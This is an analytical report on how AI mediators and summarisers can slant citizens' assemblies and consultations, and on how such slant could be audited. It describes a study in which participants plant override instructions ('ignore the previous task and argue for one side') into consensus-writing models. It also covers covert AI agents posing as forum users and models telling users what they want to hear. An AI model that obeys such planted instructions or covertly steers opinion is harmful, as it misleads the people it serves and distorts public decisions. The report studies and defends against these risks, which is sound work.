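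Participants in the writing experiments paid close attention to a subject while exposed to a hidden slant, and their opinions shifted. These experiments are therefore a better guide to what a slanted drafter or assistant could do than eight weeks of casual chat, although their slants were far stronger than any found in audits of summaries.

A mediator's group statement or summary also differs from a conversation in being a fixed text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms directly. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a written message, an advantage of 41 per cent, which implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers had told the model to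 persuade, so 7 points is closer to an upper limit for a deliberately slanted summary than a forecast for an ordinary one.

Slanted text also affects some readers more than others. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for or against higher US defence spending without disclosing that they had a side. Moderates tended to move towards the chatbot's position. People with strong views, particularly those at the ideological extremes, more often resisted, and some became firmer in their original views. An assembly chosen by lottery will include many people who have given its subject little thought, so it may be easier to steer than a meeting of campaigners.

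People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. In the DeepMind study, facilitators did shift money between charities. One difference is that those participants had to agree with two strangers, so a figure from the facilitator was useful even if it persuaded nobody.

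### When everyone gets the same frame

Discussion might correct a slant, since people hear other points of view. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), using articles about a proposal to limit money in US election campaigns. One version presented the proposal as a question of free speech, and the other as a question of special interests' influence. As in other framing studies, people who read different versions and did not discuss them came away with different opinions.

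Some participants then talked in small groups. The difference disappeared in groups that included readers of both articles, but talking did not reduce it in groups where everyone had read the same article.

Assembly members who receive a single AI summary resemble the groups who had all read the same article. They can discuss it carefully for a whole afternoon and still not notice what it left out. The same applies to the four final drafts in the Habermas Machine, which all come from one model. Traditional assemblies have an advantage here, perhaps an unplanned one, because each table produces its own account of the discussion, with its own omissions, and the differences show up when the tables report back.

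The comparison is inexact because assembly members hear from experts who disagree, and they bring ideas from the news, their jobs and their families. A summary is one of several framings they encounter, while Druckman and Nelson's participants had just read a single article on a subject that many of them probably knew little about. The problem is likely to be worst for points that only a few people hold and no speaker raises, since nobody else in the room will supply them.

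Organisers could give different tables different summaries, which would work best if the summaries had different slants. Separate runs of one model will vary in wording, but Zhu and colleagues found that all 18 models they tested represented unusual opinions worse than common ones. If every summary neglects the same people, swapping summaries between tables will not correct the omission.

Druckman and Nelson also found that the framing effect had faded after about ten days, even among people who had not talked. This suggests that slanted text may not change opinions for long, but it could still affect an assembly's decision, because members often vote within hours of reading the summary. If they returned to their earlier opinions two weeks later, the government would already have their recommendation.

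### Influence that resembles human deliberation

A model may change people's minds by telling them something true, so a shift in opinion is not suspect merely because a model caused it. *DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, is an attempt to separate good influence from bad without deciding which policies are right. It uses Fishkin's deliberative polls as the standard. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as reading balanced material and debating with other citizens, that is some evidence that the model's influence is benign.

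The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, made by OpenAI (GPT-5), Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 policy topics with their model, typically for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel.

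Of the people who discussed policy, 44 per cent said that the conversation had changed their views. That figure alone is little evidence of steering, because people also change their views after balanced conversations. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) studied 83 people and found that 59 per cent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after a balanced chatbot and 33 per cent after one that agreed with them.

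The comparison with the polls is more useful. Proposals that had gained support in the human deliberations tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and those that had lost support tended to lose it. The link was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was absent among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it. Hewitt and colleagues also found the link among supporters of each party separately.

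This is evidence against the idea that the models were pushing people in arbitrary or partisan directions. It doesn't establish that their influence was legitimate, partly because a correlation isn't affected by a uniform shift. Suppose support for three proposals changed by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 points in a deliberative poll, and a model changed it by +0.6, +0.3 and +0.9. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the model moved support for every proposal 0.4 points higher than deliberation did, and turned a small loss into a gain. An auditor looking for slant would need to examine that difference for each proposal.

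The AI conversations also did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, which human deliberation had done. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the AI conversations it widened by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, whereas the polls had reduced it by about 0.13, but the growth was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which citizens of the other party are less inclined to do, but did not test this.

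The difference matters for legitimacy because people value deliberation for more than its conclusions. Members of a deliberative poll have to listen to opponents and answer them, and can question competing experts. A person chatting alone with a model does none of this, even if both people end up supporting the same tax. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the model may change people's views by different means, and they advise developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model trained to reproduce the results of past polls could learn which views to move people toward without learning to give them good reasons.

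Human deliberation is not a neutral standard either, because somebody chooses the briefing material and the experts. Language models have probably learned from much the same reports and newspapers that poll organisers use. If those sources lean one way, the poll and the model will lean the same way, and their shared slant will count as agreement on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model may sometimes be right and the poll wrong, because the model has information that the participants lacked.

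The six models had almost the same effect on opinions. The researchers found a significant difference on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and it disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. Participants noticed differences in style, and rated DeepSeek's conversations as more enjoyable and convincing than GPT-5's. The similarity in effect, like that among the 18 models Zhu and colleagues tested, is evidence against the theory that each maker tilts its model towards its own interests. If a council switched supplier because members disliked the old mediator, the new one might be more pleasant but influence opinions just as much.

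About half of the proposals concerned chatbots, including whether they should use people's past conversations without telling them. AI companies share a stake in these questions, so similar behaviour across six models is less reassuring here than on taxes or voting. Meta, which makes one of the six models, also ran the deliberations that supplied the standard for these proposals, together with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Because the lab was involved and the participants were ordinary citizens, it is unlikely that Meta dictated the results. But a city holding an assembly on AI could not treat agreement between a company's model and that company's forum as independent evidence that the mediator was fair.

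## Whether anyone can aim the slant, and whether it grows

The writing assistants that shifted people's views of social media had secret instructions to take a side. An assistant in a citizens' assembly would more likely have instructions to help members say what they already think. If it slanted their words anyway, no one may have intended the slant, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires that the accused party intended the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how far ordinary models change the opinions in texts they rewrite. It also models what happens when people keep exchanging rewritten texts, and traces the slant of one commercial tool to a single line of its instructions.

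### Rewriting posts under orders to keep the meaning

The researchers collected Twitter (now X) posts and single sentences from the web that people had written for or against 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and school uniforms. They had nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) improve the posts and turn the sentences into posts, with instructions to make the text clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

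Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its meaning with texts that people had labelled. The slant is the score after rewriting minus the score before. One Twitter user joked that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently made them ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.704. A Llama model rewrote it as a proud declaration about standing up for equality, which scored 0.965, a slant of about 0.26 in favour of feminism.

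In the main analysis, the researchers left out rewrites that crossed to the other side of the question, because the writer would probably reject them. The remaining rewrites were still slanted. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, moved Twitter posts towards approval on five of six topics and towards disapproval on the sixth, atheism. The direction is clearer in the rewrites that did change sides, and the table gives the percentage that did.

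| Topic | Change of side | Gemma 3 12B (Google) | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Ministral 3 8B (Mistral) | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Against to for | 61% | 19% | 59% | 36% |
| Feminism | For to against | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Gun control | Against to for | 32% | 21% | 32% | 15% |
| Gun control | For to against | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Death penalty | Against to for | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
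| Death penalty | For to against | 22% | 11% | 23% | 15% |
| Atheism | Against to for | 1.3% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Atheism | For to against | 19% | 1.5% | 19% | 8% |

Models from American, French and Chinese companies mostly moved people's words in the same direction. The exception in the table is GPT-5.6 Luna on atheism. Luna, the only one of the nine models that people can't download, usually reversed a post's position less often than the others, but it still turned a fifth of the posts against gun control into posts supporting it.

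These percentages probably overstate the problem. The scoring software misjudges nearly one in five human posts about feminism, and because the researchers used only originals it had scored correctly, a misjudged rewrite shows up as a change of side. The software may also tend to score polished, upbeat prose as "for", whatever its argument. But such errors would have to run almost entirely in one direction to produce 61 per cent against 0.4 per cent, and some changes are obvious to any reader. One person posted in mock horror about ice cracking in summer, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral took the sarcasm literally, dropped the hashtag and produced a call for climate action. A model that often misses irony will misrepresent the views of whichever side uses more of it.

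AI companies have no obvious stake in gun control or the death penalty, so the models' shared slant on these issues points to similar training data more than to owners' interests. A shared slant also weakens majority voting as a safeguard. According to Computer Weekly, the Department for Transport's consultation tool assigns a theme to a reply only if a majority of models agree. Voting removes errors that models make independently, but it would not remove a slant they all share.

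Asking a model for its opinions is a poor way to find this slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement on each topic, then compared the view it expressed with the slant of its rewriting, and found a correlation of only 0.41. The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked but tended to weaken atheists' posts. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). A check of that kind could miss the slant in a rewritten post that reads well on its own, because the slant is visible only in comparison with the original.

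### How a slant grows or shrinks

To work out what happens when people answer each other's rewritten texts, the researchers adapted a model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Friedkin, Johnsen and others have since tested the original model on small groups, book clubs and the Paris climate negotiations.

Each person starts with an original view between 0 and 1. In every round they form a new view by mixing the original one with what they hear from others. The weight on the original view is λ (lambda), which measures stubbornness:

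new view = λ × original view + (1 − λ) × average of others' views

An AI now sits between them. It pulls every view it passes on towards a neutral point ν (nu), the one position it would leave unchanged. The strength of the pull is 1 − m:

view passed on = m × real view + (1 − m) × ν

If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, a person's new view is 30 per cent their original view, 63 per cent what others really think and 7 per cent the AI's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who never changes their mind and whom everyone listens to a little.

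If people are equally stubborn and nobody has more influence overall than anyone else, the group's average follows the same rule:

new average = λ × original average + (1 − λ) × [m × current average + (1 − m) × ν]

The average stops moving when the new value equals the current one. Solving for that value and subtracting the original average gives

lasting shift = one-off slant × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

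The one-off slant is how far the AI would move the average by rewriting everyone's view once, before anyone reacted. It equals (1 − m) × (ν − original average). If the group's average starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9, the one-off slant is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.89, so the lasting shift is about 0.057. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.625, and the slant shrinks to about 0.019.

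With this AI, the slant grows only if λ, the weight people give their original view, is below about 0.47. The growth also takes more than one round. In the first round, people discount what they hear, so the average view moves by less than 0.03. After that, the AI rewrites views that have already moved, and the shift builds up until the pull of the original views balances it.

| Rounds | Shift if λ = 0.3 | Shift if λ = 0.6 |
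|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| No limit | 0.057 | 0.019 |

The direction of the slant depends on the group as well as the AI. A mediator with a neutral point of 0.8 would move a town up if it started at 0.5 and down if it started at 0.9. If every assembly in a country used this mediator, their conclusions would become more alike, whatever local people had thought beforehand.

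The researchers also ran simulations without the simplifying assumptions. They used real maps of who follows whom on Twitter (about 81,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus, and estimated the AI's pull from Gemma's rewrites. In their main comparison, 60 per cent of users let the AI edit everything they posted. After 100 rounds, the shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off slant. Shifts were largest when people were not very stubborn, and when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

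The 8.9 comes from the most extreme combination of settings, and a ratio can be large because the one-off slant is tiny. The simulation used real networks, but it drew starting opinions at random, and its users never rejected an edit. The scores are also a weak point because they measure a program's confidence that a text is in favour. The simulation assumes that readers would perceive the writer's opinion as having changed by the same amount, but no human readers took part. In one variation, simulated users became less stubborn when those around them disagreed with their original view, and the average opinion ended up less far in the AI's direction, though the main simulations suggest that less stubborn people are easier to move. Nobody has yet measured this kind of growth among real users.

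### Whether the model fits a deliberation

The formula for a social network applies to a deliberating group only if members learn what the others think mainly through the mediator and nobody has more influence than anyone else. A Habermas Machine group meets the first condition because everyone reads the same statement, and it meets the second if the statement gives each opinion equal weight. Members of an assembly who talk across a table also hear plenty of unedited opinion, which weakens the AI's influence.

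For the slant to grow, the mediator must also lean the same way in each round, and its output must shape what members say next. The Habermas Machine meets these conditions only in part, because its second set of drafts also draws on members' original opinions and critiques, which should pull the text back toward their views. In the network model, nobody objects because people can't tell a neighbour's real view from the rewritten one.

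If λ is 0.3, about 60 per cent of the eventual shift happens within two rounds. An assembly that received a slanted summary after each of five sessions would undergo about 90 per cent of it. Whether the final shift would be larger than the one-off slant depends mostly on how stubborn members are, and the evidence on that conflicts. In 75 of Tessler and colleagues' groups, members read each other's opinions without a mediator and came no closer to agreement, which suggests a high λ. The groups that divided money among charities often agreed completely after a five-minute chat, which suggests a low λ, but they had a reward for agreeing.

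The formula also gives a view that arrives through the AI the same weight as one that comes straight from a neighbour. Tessler and colleagues' results suggest that members give a mediator's text extra weight, perhaps because they take it as the voice of the whole group. If so, the slant could have a larger effect than the formula predicts.

Experiments that repeatedly exposed people to AI show little sign that the slant grows. The covert chatbot that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested barely moved its users in eight weeks. But each person talked to it alone, so users did not pass slanted views on to one another, which is the step that produces growth in the model. The shift in the model also lasts only while the AI keeps rewriting, after which the average drifts back to where it began. The effect of open persuasion fades too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026)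 reports that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again in September 2026.

### One line of instructions

X's "Explain this post" button asks Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to add background to another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok the instructions that X publishes for this feature, along with 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok answered five times for each post, with three short claims per answer, which made 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

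On pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. On pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. The third tells Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and to remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) That line widened the gap in support by 20 points. When the researchers removed it, they could no longer detect a lean in either direction. None of the other three guidelines had this effect.

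The line doesn't mention abortion. Grok presumably treats pro-choice arguments as the mainstream narrative, so an author who only wanted less conventional answers would also have got a pro-life slant. The audit covers only 2016 posts on one topic and uses one model to judge another, so it can't show how the button behaves on taxes or immigration. But it shows that whoever writes the instructions for a mediator can tilt the mediator with a few words that most readers would find harmless.

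A plainer instruction can also change the slant. The researchers added one sentence before Gemma's rewriting instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. Gemma was still told to keep the writer's meaning, but its slant followed the added sentence. Its lean in favour of abortion weakened as the sentence became more conservative, and eventually reversed. A workshop abstract for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes such biases as "easily controllable".

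Slanting a model's answers is easier than controlling them reliably, as xAI found in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler for several hours. *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) reports that xAI ran tests and traced the posts to three lines of instructions that an update had added by mistake. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. People had written those lines, but according to xAI nobody wanted the result.

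Musk wants Grok to differ from its rivals on politics. In March 2026, according to Fox News, he and xAI were promoting it as the only "non-woke" AI, though they describe this as truthfulness, not a slant. Musk has therefore publicly chosen a general direction for Grok, but he has not necessarily chosen how it would change a post about abortion.

The owner's choices can also outweigh what models have in common. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97 per cent, as IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to choose when asked the same question.

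Parikh then switched off web search for 30 of the races. GPT-6.1 Sol still named the Democrat in 24, but Grok named nobody in 27 and Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. So most of Grok's lean seems to have come from what it searched for and which sites it relied on. A company supplying a briefing assistant to an assembly could slant it the same way, by choosing the documents it searches without changing the model. UA.News adds that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra fragments of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so a city that published its own instructions to such a model would not be disclosing all the text the model received.

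### Participants can aim it too

Group members may also be able to tilt a mediator, because it reads whatever they write. Someone can submit an instruction instead of an opinion, such as an order to ignore the previous task and argue for one side. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this by planting hostile texts among opinions from Tessler and colleagues' 2023 data and having off-the-shelf models write the group's consensus. Some of his 40 texts gave direct orders, while others cited invented polls or Nobel laureates, appealed to emotion or insisted that agreement was impossible.

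The models were widely vulnerable, especially when the group was almost evenly divided, which is when a lobby would most want to tip it. Calm texts that read like instructions worked best. Combining a filter for such texts, a structured list of each member's position and extra training substantially reduced the failures, though Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors warn that better filters may encourage subtler attacks. These were simulations, with no members to vote on the result. Four real people who had opposed Scottish independence would probably reject a statement endorsing it, but members of a divided group might not know anything was wrong.

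### Evidence of deliberate use

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately slanting the AI mediator of an assembly or a consultation. In the known cases, people flooded a consultation with comments from outside. In June 2025, the Los Angeles area's air quality board rejected a proposed fee on gas water heaters and furnaces after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

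Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an item. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the board rejected the plan seven to five, and that the consultant behind the campaign claimed in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had helped defeat it. But the consultant had a service to advertise, and one board member who opposed the plan cited its cost to households. Wilkins also notes that it isn't clear where in the campaign anyone used AI.

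There are signs of corporate money in similar disputes. Chevron gave $150,000 to a group accused of using AI to fight a rule on gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). Dutch journalists reported that Philip Morris had concealed its identity behind an AI tool that generated a large share of nearly 90,000 responses to the EU's tobacco consultation, and Génération Sans Tabac bases its accusation against the company on their investigation. If the journalists are right, an identified company had a motive and hid its role, but it slanted the responses officials received, not the tool used to summarise them.

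*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the case that comes closest to covert steering inside a discussion. Researchers at the University of Zurich put AI agents into an online debating forum without telling its users, and later abandoned the experiment. The agents posed as ordinary participants but did not run or summarise the discussion.

It is hard to tell whether a slant in an official summary is deliberate. BetaKit notes that the main points of Canada's AI consultation echo what the prime minister and the AI minister had already been advocating. The similarity could mean that someone steered the summary, that officials recognised familiar ideas more readily when they edited it, or that many respondents agreed with the government. The ministry did not publish the instructions it gave its models, and without those and the models' first drafts, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

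Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI beats expert humans at persuasion in studies, yet there is no evidence that it works in the real world, even though every political campaign could use it. This is a fair reason to doubt that large, deliberate campaigns are already succeeding unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about mediators, because public bodies have only recently begun to use them and few outsiders have been able to compare the original contributions with the result.

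A slant could also come to serve the organisers without anybody aiming it. The paper on charity allocation, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, warns against choosing facilitators by how much people like them, because their behaviour may drift towards satisfying the organisers rather than the group. If a council tried three mediators and renewed the contract of the one whose reports caused the least trouble, after several renewals it would probably have a mediator that plays down complaints, even though nobody told it to.

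## How this kind of capture can be detected and contested

An AI facilitator could change what people think without an auditor being able to detect it from the summary, because the summary would accurately reflect their new views. Coverage, the measure Mahajan used in Canada, might even improve, because views that have become alike are easier to represent in a short text.

Proposed standards for AI in consultations tend not to require finding out what the same people would have concluded without the AI. In an essay for Reboot Democracy, for example, Noveck calls for fidelity to what people said, room for disagreement, links back to the evidence, a right to contest the result and a clear connection to decisions. These requirements are sensible, but a steered assembly could meet all of them.

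An auditor can catch a slanted summary by comparing it with the existing submissions. To catch steering during a discussion, researchers need comparison groups that discuss the same question without the model or with a different one.

### What a test for steering costs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each arm of such a test, meaning each set of participants who get the same treatment:

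n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of individual answers and δ (delta) is the shift that researchers want to detect. Using 16 gives them about a four-in-five chance of finding a real shift of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no shift.

In the charity experiment, one charity's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with an AI facilitator. If individual allocations have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 212 people per arm (16 × 400 ÷ 30.25) to detect that shift.

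The rule treats every answer as independent, but people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by 1 + (group size − 1) × the correlation between members. For groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.

| Shift to detect | People per arm if answers are independent | People per arm in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
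| 5.5 points | 212 | 424 |
| 3 points | about 710 | about 1,420 |
| 1 point | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The DeepMind experiment had only about 225 people per charity in each condition. On these assumptions, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 7.5 points or more, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the 5.5 figure. The numbers depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation, and would all fall by three-quarters if it were 10 points.

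Whole assemblies are much harder to test because all the members influence one another. With 100 members and a correlation of 0.5, the sample-size multiplier is 50.5, and detecting a 5.5-point shift would take about 107 assemblies per arm. Even with a correlation of 0.05, it would take 13 per arm, which is more than any city could run alone.

Organisers can reduce the number of people needed by asking members for their views before the discussion as well as after it. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, they account for about half of the variance, which roughly halves the number needed. Organisers can also assign mediators to tables at random. They could then detect a difference of about 11 points in an assembly of 200 people, seated in threes and split between two mediators, or about 2.5 points by pooling the results of twenty such assemblies.

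Comparing tables mediated by two different AI models will miss any bias the models share, so some tables need a human facilitator or no facilitator. The comparison also can't show whether a shift in opinion was harmful, because a fair facilitator changes minds too. A national body would have to run the comparison because it involves coordinating many assemblies with different hosts and questions.

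### Publishing the submissions and the instructions

Publication has a better record than the other safeguards that public bodies and companies have tried. Canada's innovation ministry released the raw responses to its AI consultation, which let Mahajan identify the critics whom the official summaries covered worst. X publishes the instructions for Grok's "Explain this post" button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the button's pro-life lean to one guideline.

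The Canadian ministry withheld its instructions and the models' first drafts, which limited what outsiders could learn. A full record would include the submissions, the instructions, the model's version number, its first draft and the final text.

A full transcript of a live discussion would give only weak evidence of steering. An auditor could count how often the facilitator asked about cost rather than safety, or how often it repeated each member's proposals. But a good facilitator might spend longer on the subject that members found harder, so the counts mean little without a comparison group.

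Publication also threatens privacy. Zaghouani proposes letting members trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it, but accepts that this conflicts with confidentiality. In a group of five, it could reveal who objected to what. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose how much to share, adding statistical noise to published totals and deleting data that organisers no longer need. Organisers should probably also wait until a consultation closes to publish the tool's instructions, since a lobby could use them to tailor its replies.

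### Auditing coverage

A coverage audit can catch omissions that mainly affect one side if the auditor checks each group of respondents separately. Mahajan has released a free tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that lets officials score a draft summary and revise it before publication. The Canadian audit examined summaries that were already official, so it doesn't show whether officials would use the scores to write better ones.

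The score will become less informative if departments start writing their summaries to improve it. Mahajan had software choose six real responses that together resembled the whole set as closely as possible. Their measured distance from the full set, where lower is better, was 0.594 for education and 0.580 for trust, compared with 0.706 and 0.684 for the official summaries. The six responses scored better even though they are not a usable summary. A department could therefore improve its score by borrowing respondents' phrases without adding any of their arguments.

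If a ministry printed the quotations the software selects beside the official text, readers could compare the ministry's prose with the way people actually wrote, and no official would have picked them. Unusual opinions would still rarely appear, because the software looks for responses that resemble many others.

### Asking several models

Agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that all 18 models it tested neglected unusual opinions. Disagreement between them is more useful. *When Models Disagree* (2026) tested several models on 1,260 comments that people sent to the US Department of Agriculture about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. With default settings, switching models changed the overall pattern of interpretations more than rewording the instructions did. A council's choice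 of model may therefore matter more than how it words its instructions. This may not hold for instructions that push in a particular direction, as one of Grok's did.

Comments that models interpret differently often contain more than one argument, so officials could read those comments in full. But the researchers found that giving the models an expert's list of categories hid the deep disagreements without resolving them. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that the rule will cost too much and that customers won't buy the vegetables anyway. If the list has a category for cost to business but none for doubts about demand, every model may put the comment in the cost category. The majority vote in the UK Department for Transport's tool similarly discards minority readings that could have helped officials decide which comments to read.

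### Letting participants respond

Written critiques gave minorities more weight in the Habermas Machine's statements, and some commercial tools now let people correct a summary on the spot. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that records small-group conversations on participants' phones and identifies themes before anyone leaves, so people can challenge its interpretation while they still remember what they said.

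Dembrane's maker claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, with clients including Amsterdam and Vienna. That figure measures use, not how often participants found errors or whether anyone fixed them. Zaghouani warns that features for contesting a text can become a performance if institutions don't respond to objections, and proposes exit surveys that ask participants whether anyone addressed their objections. Consultation Guru adds that better analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative.

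A critique round helps people who notice that a text misrepresents them. It does little for people whose minds the facilitator has already changed, because they will see nothing to correct.

Some assemblies already record minority statements, which protect dissent that survives the discussion because officials learn who rejected a proposal and why. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that an AI could help participants write dissenting notes, and that a system like the Habermas Machine could then identify the notes with broad support and show them to the group. That would suit factual corrections, but a minority's objection would again have to win over the majority before people saw it. It would be safer to let dissenters write their own text and publish it unedited.

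This safeguard also works only if some dissenters remain. If a mediator has persuaded four of an assembly's six opponents, the other two may feel too isolated to write anything. Organisers could record each member's view before the first session, which would at least show how many opponents there were at the start.

### Human review

Officials reviewed the Canadian summaries at several stages, and the summaries still gave little space to the most hostile respondents. Reviewers may also anchor on the AI's answer, so a department that reports only how often reviewers agree with the AI may be measuring how often they defer to it. The Department for Transport has tested its tool against people who had not seen its output, and other departments could do the same with a random sample of each consultation.

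Reviewers can also add their own slant. In *When Models Disagree*, a human annotator's revisions often introduced framings that none of the models had produced. Those additions may have been insights the models missed, or the annotator's own opinions. Keeping both the original and revised versions would let an outsider judge.

### Separating the stake from the choice of model

A summary is easier to trust if the people who choose the model, write its instructions and approve its output have no stake in the answer. Requiring this would prevent the most obvious kind of deliberate slant, in which a department tries several tools and keeps the one whose summary it likes best. It would not correct a bias that all the available models share.

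In the UK, according to DSIT, the science department, a central team built Consult with no outside supplier and offers it free to other departments, so a department consulting on its own policy doesn't write the tool's instructions. But its officials still approve and edit the list of themes. An independent analyst could do this instead, or at least review any theme that officials want to delete.

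Zaghouani recommends independent auditors with access to a system's logs, and contracts that limit how organisers may use its output in later decisions. The logs would let an auditor see, for example, whether someone had generated a summary 20 times and published the most favourable version, which the final text alone would not show.

### What lobbyists must disclose

People paid to lobby the US Congress or federal agencies generally have to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Every quarter they report who their clients are, roughly how much they earned, which issues they worked on and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. In the EU, lobbyists must join the Transparency Register before they can meet a European commissioner. The register lists their clients, their goals and what they spend.

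Lobbying disclosure rules apply to people who try to influence decisions on somebody's behalf. A company that supplies a summariser is selling software, and an official who writes its instructions is doing a public job, so neither would normally have to register for that work. A telecoms lobbyist who contacts an agency about a proposed rule must list the agency in a quarterly report, but no lobbying register will record an engineer at an AI company changing one line of the instructions used to summarise comments on the same rule.

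Lobbying registers have large gaps too. They don't record what the lobbyist said, and the US act doesn't cover campaigns that urge the public to contact officials, such as the one the broadband companies funded. But journalists can use the registers to find out whom to ask. For an AI mediator, the equivalent would be a public entry that records who chose the model, who wrote the instructions, who paid and when any of these changed.

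### What EU law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined whether the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, or its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, would stop AI from slanting what users write and read. They concluded that such a slant is problematic but legal. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026.

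Article 50 applies differently to each role a mediator can play. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a system that talks to people directly must make clear that it is an AI, so an AI facilitator in an assembly would have to identify itself as one. This duty falls on the provider, which can be a public authority that builds a system for its own use.

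Systems that generate text must also add a mark that software can detect. The guidelines exempt translations, transcripts and light editing, but not summaries or rewriting that changes the meaning. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of recent amendments to the act.

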